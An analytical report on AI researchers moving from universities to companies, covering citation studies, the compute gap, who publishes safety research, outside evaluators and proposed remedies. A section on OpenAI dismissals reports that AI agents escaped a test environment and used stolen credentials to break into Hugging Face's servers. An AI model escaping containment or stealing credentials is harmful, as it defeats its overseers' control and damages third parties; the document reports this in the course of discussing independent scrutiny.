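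In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) studied 3,965 AI researchers who held university and company posts at the same time, and compared the papers each person wrote with each team. Company involvement raised citations by 12% to 44%, depending on the method. The raw difference in citations between company and university papers was 202%, mostly because companies had hired stronger researchers. Company involvement also shifted topics towards areas such as language processing and away from medicine and physics. These results are encouraging about partial departures, but they cover only papers that companies allowed researchers to publish, and they don't show what happens when a researcher gives up the university post.

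Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* that the two sectors contribute different things. They compared AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether the authors worked in academia, industry or both. Among papers from 2015, those from industry-only teams were 74% more likely than those from academic teams to be in the most cited 10%. Industry teams still had a citation advantage after the researchers accounted for field, team size and seniority. The researchers also counted leading language and vision models from 2022 and found 25 from industry teams and two from academic teams.

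Academic teams did better on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper. One highly novel paper combined Bayesian statistics with neural networks to read chest X-rays. Mixed teams with first and last authors from industry produced influential but conventional work, while those with first and last authors from academia tended to produce novel but less influential work.

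If this is right, moving researchers into companies changes the kind of research done, even if its total value stays the same. But unusual references are only a rough sign of new ideas, and citations are not a neutral measure here, because Liang and colleagues found that industry teams disproportionately cite each other. They also compared teams and did not follow individuals through a move. The 2025 results from Jurowetzki and colleagues provide that missing evidence for novelty. The studies disagree on influence, probably largely because some measure the papers that companies publish and others measure a researcher's whole output.

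### Less knowledge or less public knowledge

A researcher who stops publishing may have stopped doing research, or may be doing just as much but sharing it only within a company. Akcigit and colleagues interpret fewer papers and more patents as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation. Miserocchi and colleagues, citing the same patent evidence, suspect that most of the decline in AI papers comes from companies keeping results to themselves.

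The patents are weak support for this. There are too few to account for the missing papers, and they aren't secret, since a patent has to describe the invention publicly even though it restricts who can use it. The Taulbee Survey is better evidence, since most of the new AI PhDs who joined companies in 2024 took research jobs. Together with industry's lead in new models, this makes it unlikely that movers' total research fell by anything like 57% or 65%. It may well have risen, given the compute that companies can offer. The research that other people can read and build on did fall, and nobody has measured how much companies learned and kept private.

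That private portion has probably grown since these data were collected. The payroll records end in 2021, and Miserocchi and colleagues' career histories end in 2023. In the mid-2010s, technology companies hired academics and let them keep publishing. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, companies began to rethink that openness after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. For researchers who have moved since then, a 65% fall in papers may be an underestimate.

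## Compute, independent scrutiny and safety research

When companies publish less, outsiders can sometimes repeat the work themselves, but for the largest AI models they would need computing equipment that few universities have. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson raised this concern in *Science* in 2023, arguing that industry had come to dominate AI research because it had more compute, data and skilled people. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), which cites their article, attributes industry's dominance to its large financial resources.

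### The compute gap

The usual evidence for the gap is industry's share of "notable" AI models. Stanford HAI counted 95 such models for 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities working together produced five, and universities alone produced one. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or many citations.

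The count is a poor guide to who does AI research in general. Universities build almost none of the notable models, but they write most of the papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected papers on these models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The senior authors were at universities for 4,851 of the papers and at companies for 1,425.

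Academic researchers work with modest equipment. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about their access to GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from cloud companies. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth. But Hao and colleagues found the same median of four GPUs among the accepted papers that reported a number.

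*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among those that gave enough detail, the median paper's hardware rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about what four Nvidia A100 GPUs can do, though four GPUs today can do much more than four could in 2020. These figures include company papers, which tended to report more hardware.

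Leading US universities have gained compute, but more slowly than industry. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, estimated that computing capacity grew about 18% a year at these universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. Over five years at those rates, compute would grow 2.3-fold at universities and about 18-fold in industry, so the ratio of industry's compute to universities' would rise almost eightfold. University clusters also serve physics, biology and other sciences, so AI researchers may have gained less than the 18% implies.

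Public money is unlikely to close this gap. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone.

The compute gap may not matter much for most published research. Chen and colleagues found that in 2020–23, the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84–90% of all reported hardware but only 27–32% of the citations. After they adjusted for topic and other differences, a tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of only about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. However, citations don't show whether a university can test a company's newest model, which is the harder problem for the brain drain thesis.

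### Do researchers leave for compute?

Zellers writes in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* that large-scale basic research at universities is hard and getting harder. Joey Gonzalez made a similar point when predicting that colleagues on leave would stay in industry.

A larger survey suggests that access to compute motivates fewer academics to leave for industry than people assume. CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers what limited their work, and more of them named talent than compute. Most of the academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues use the same survey to argue against the popular view that compute is the main barrier to AI research. In an interview with AIhub, the CSET researchers explained that academics with little compute had already chosen subfields and projects that didn't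 need much.

That explanation also means the survey can't settle the question. Academics who cared most about compute may have left before the survey, leaving behind those who could manage without it. CSET published the results in 2023, so they also provide little evidence of how researchers have responded to the AI boom since ChatGPT.

### The argument about independence

The argument that the brain drain weakens scrutiny of AI has four steps. Research on the most capable models needs resources that only companies have. Researchers join companies to get those resources. Once there, they can publish only what their employers allow. This leaves fewer qualified people outside the companies to test claims about their models or advise governments.

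In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, first published in Nature, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the outflow of researchers threatens curiosity-driven research and universities' role in "independent critique and ethical scrutiny". Linux Foundation chair Nithya Ruff adds that a field losing both its senior researchers and its hardware will still produce AI, but outsiders won't be able to examine and reproduce it.

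In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Frazier (2026) call the growing concentration of AI expertise in companies the "Silicon Tower". Company researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public, so even excellent academics are studying older technology. Chandar and Frazier worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

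Tech companies' hiring of economists has raised the same worry outside computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a Washington Post report, quotes several critics. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization studying AI's effect on workers, said the public would lose if the new recruits couldn't speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust. Brad Carson, a former university president, compared the situation to working for Exxon and wanting to write about climate change.

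Carson also reported receiving policy papers from former academics whose new employers had told them not to publish. This is the report's most direct evidence of restrictions on academics who move, but it is second-hand, and Carson didn't name the companies. Carson chairs a political fund that Anthropic supports, so the complaint doesn't come from someone hostile to the whole industry.

Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks the prospect of a company job can narrow what academics study and recommend even before they move. Casper said most people on the same floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. If Casper is right, companies influence academics they never hire, and counts of departures understate the problem.

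Jack Clark of Anthropic said the company's research gives the world better data even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Kinder expected the economists to push Anthropic and Google to release more. But Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, said records of ChatGPT use couldn't show whether a worker was about to lose a job to an AI agent.

The claim that fewer qualified people remain outside industry is the weakest of the four if it refers to all AI researchers, since the number at US universities roughly tripled in two decades. It is more plausible if it refers only to the much smaller group who know how current frontier models work, but nobody has counted them.

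### Who publishes safety research

AI safety research is a useful test case because companies that do it are studying the risks of their own products. At the conferences covered by *Whose Safety?* (2026), the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on who writes such papers. The study used AI models to classify 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and found 1,178 on safety and reliability. The universities contributed to about twice as many of these as the companies did, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' output (16% against 12%). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

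Company papers concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and pre-release testing, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives lead companies to neglect what happens after release, such as medical errors, misinformation and the effects of persuasive chatbots.

Their figures only partly support this. About 4% of company papers dealt with such high-risk areas, compared with only 6% of university papers, so academic independence made little difference to the neglect. Strauss and colleagues think one reason for the neglect is that outsiders lack data. Companies hold the records of how people use their models and how the models fail, and academics who want access often need company approval to publish.

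Other studies, which cover AI in general and not just safety, suggest that companies have become less present at conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. The remaining company papers were better documented, possibly because companies were publishing only work that no longer gave them an advantage. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a 14% decline since 2020 in the share of papers with industry funding, and suggests that companies may be moving to their own publication channels.

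No published study appears to have followed safety researchers from universities into companies and measured whether their topics or openness changed. The comparisons between sectors can't show whether moving changes researchers' topics, because those who already prefer to work on alignment rather than bias may be the ones who choose companies. Paper counts, such as the 80 papers found in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), also miss work that companies keep private. The career records show that AI researchers in general publish fewer papers after a move. The same may well be true of safety researchers, but the fall may not be as large, since companies have reasons to publicize safety work.

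### The case for working inside

Joining a company lets some researchers do more for safety. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics, and his move probably added someone to safety research. When Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor of computer science, went to Google DeepMind to work on safety and alignment, however, a university lost an established AI researcher.

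*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* explains why a company may be the better place to do safety research. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities requires access to that model, often before release and with fewer restrictions than customers have. Researchers who build models with a particular flaw to test whether safety methods can catch it also benefit from a company's models and equipment. Even interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems to be moving towards work that needs more compute.

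This is a good argument for having some safety researchers in companies, and it would be worrying if the people who build the most powerful models had no such colleagues. But the argument is about solving technical problems, and an employee who can solve them may still have little influence over what the company decides. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes Turner's failed attempt to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon, which included appeals to senior leaders. This makes it harder to assume that working inside a company brings influence, though it is one person's account of a dispute about military use and doesn't show that technical safety work inside Google is ineffective.

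### Open models and outside evaluators

University researchers can do a good deal without a company's help. They can study the inner workings of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and retrain them for experiments. Hao and colleagues found that foundation-model researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most.

Training small models also takes less computing than it used to. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues combined known ways of saving time and memory, and estimated that a university could train it on four A100 GPUs in 18 days, less than 40% of the original GPU time. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would still take 170 days on the same four GPUs, and companies' largest models have had around a trillion parameters.

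Academics can also combine several sources of compute. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes how researchers in David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University try out ideas on workstations with about one GPU per researcher, move larger experiments to shared university machines, and run the largest on clusters operated by non-profit organizations.

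These methods work well for questions about language models in general, but they can't verify a company's claim about a model it keeps closed. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and offered 45 only through an interface that lets outsiders send requests but not inspect the model. Outsiders can test how such a model behaves, but they usually can't determine why it behaves that way.

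Researchers can also leave universities for independent evaluators and government institutes, which is a loss to teaching but not necessarily to independent scrutiny. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers using a list of organizations that includes the non-profits METR and Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, alongside companies and university centres. Some evaluators and government institutes also get access that academics don't, though usually only if a company agrees.

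### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how useful this access can be and how much it depends on the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

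In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called their conduct a breach of trust but gave few details.

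The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company. They feared that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

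The public evidence doesn't establish which account is right. A confidentiality rule can protect information a company has good reason to keep private, and it can also stop employees from telling an evaluator something important. On either account, OpenAI decided what its employees could share with METR and could dismiss them for sharing more. A professor would have had much better protection from OpenAI but probably wouldn't have known anything worth sharing. The case supports the claim that employment limits what safety researchers can say, and the reply that some of the most important knowledge is available only to insiders.

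### Proposed remedies

People who want to strengthen universities have proposed public compute, better pay, joint appointments and publicly funded models. There is little evidence that any of these would keep researchers in universities.

Public compute is the furthest along. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US government's pilot of a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The award is smaller than the $45 million that Shu and colleagues report Texas A&M University is investing in a single cluster of 760 GPUs, but it covers operations rather than a new machine.

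It's also unclear who would benefit. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the universities with the most research activity used about three-quarters of the computing time on existing national systems. CSET warned that large new grants of compute could widen this inequality. In its survey, more researchers wanted grant funding than any other kind of government help. Grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new awards in the 2025 financial year, when the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

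Some universities may try to attract researchers with their own computing equipment. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* predicts that institutions investing in computing infrastructure now will be the ones able to recruit top AI researchers in three years. That may be right about competition between universities, but CSET's survey gives little reason to expect that more compute would stop many academics from leaving for companies.

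Schneier and Sanders want universities to take the opposite approach to pay from companies by raising stipends for graduate students and salaries for postdocs, limiting pay for star professors, and rewarding work such as advising governments or maintaining free software. They cite evidence that researchers accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that allow publication than for comparable jobs that forbid it. Researchers evidently value openness, but a 20% pay cut is far smaller than the gap between company and university pay for top AI researchers.

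Joint appointments would keep professors teaching part-time, but they do less to protect independence, because a professor who depends on a company for income, data or compute has a reason to be careful about criticizing it. Nobody seems to have tested whether people with joint appointments stay at their universities longer than they otherwise would.

Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland built Apertus, a publicly funded language model. Its code, parameters, training data and development process are all open, so academics can study the complete system, which most commercial open-weight models do not allow. Its developers did not try to match the most powerful commercial models, so it cannot replace access to those models for safety testing.

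Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders more access instead of trying to stop researchers from leaving. Companies would provide privacy-protected records of how their high-risk systems behave in use. Academics with verified credentials could study limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the full records. Companies that take part would receive legal protection, because the records could expose them to lawsuits.
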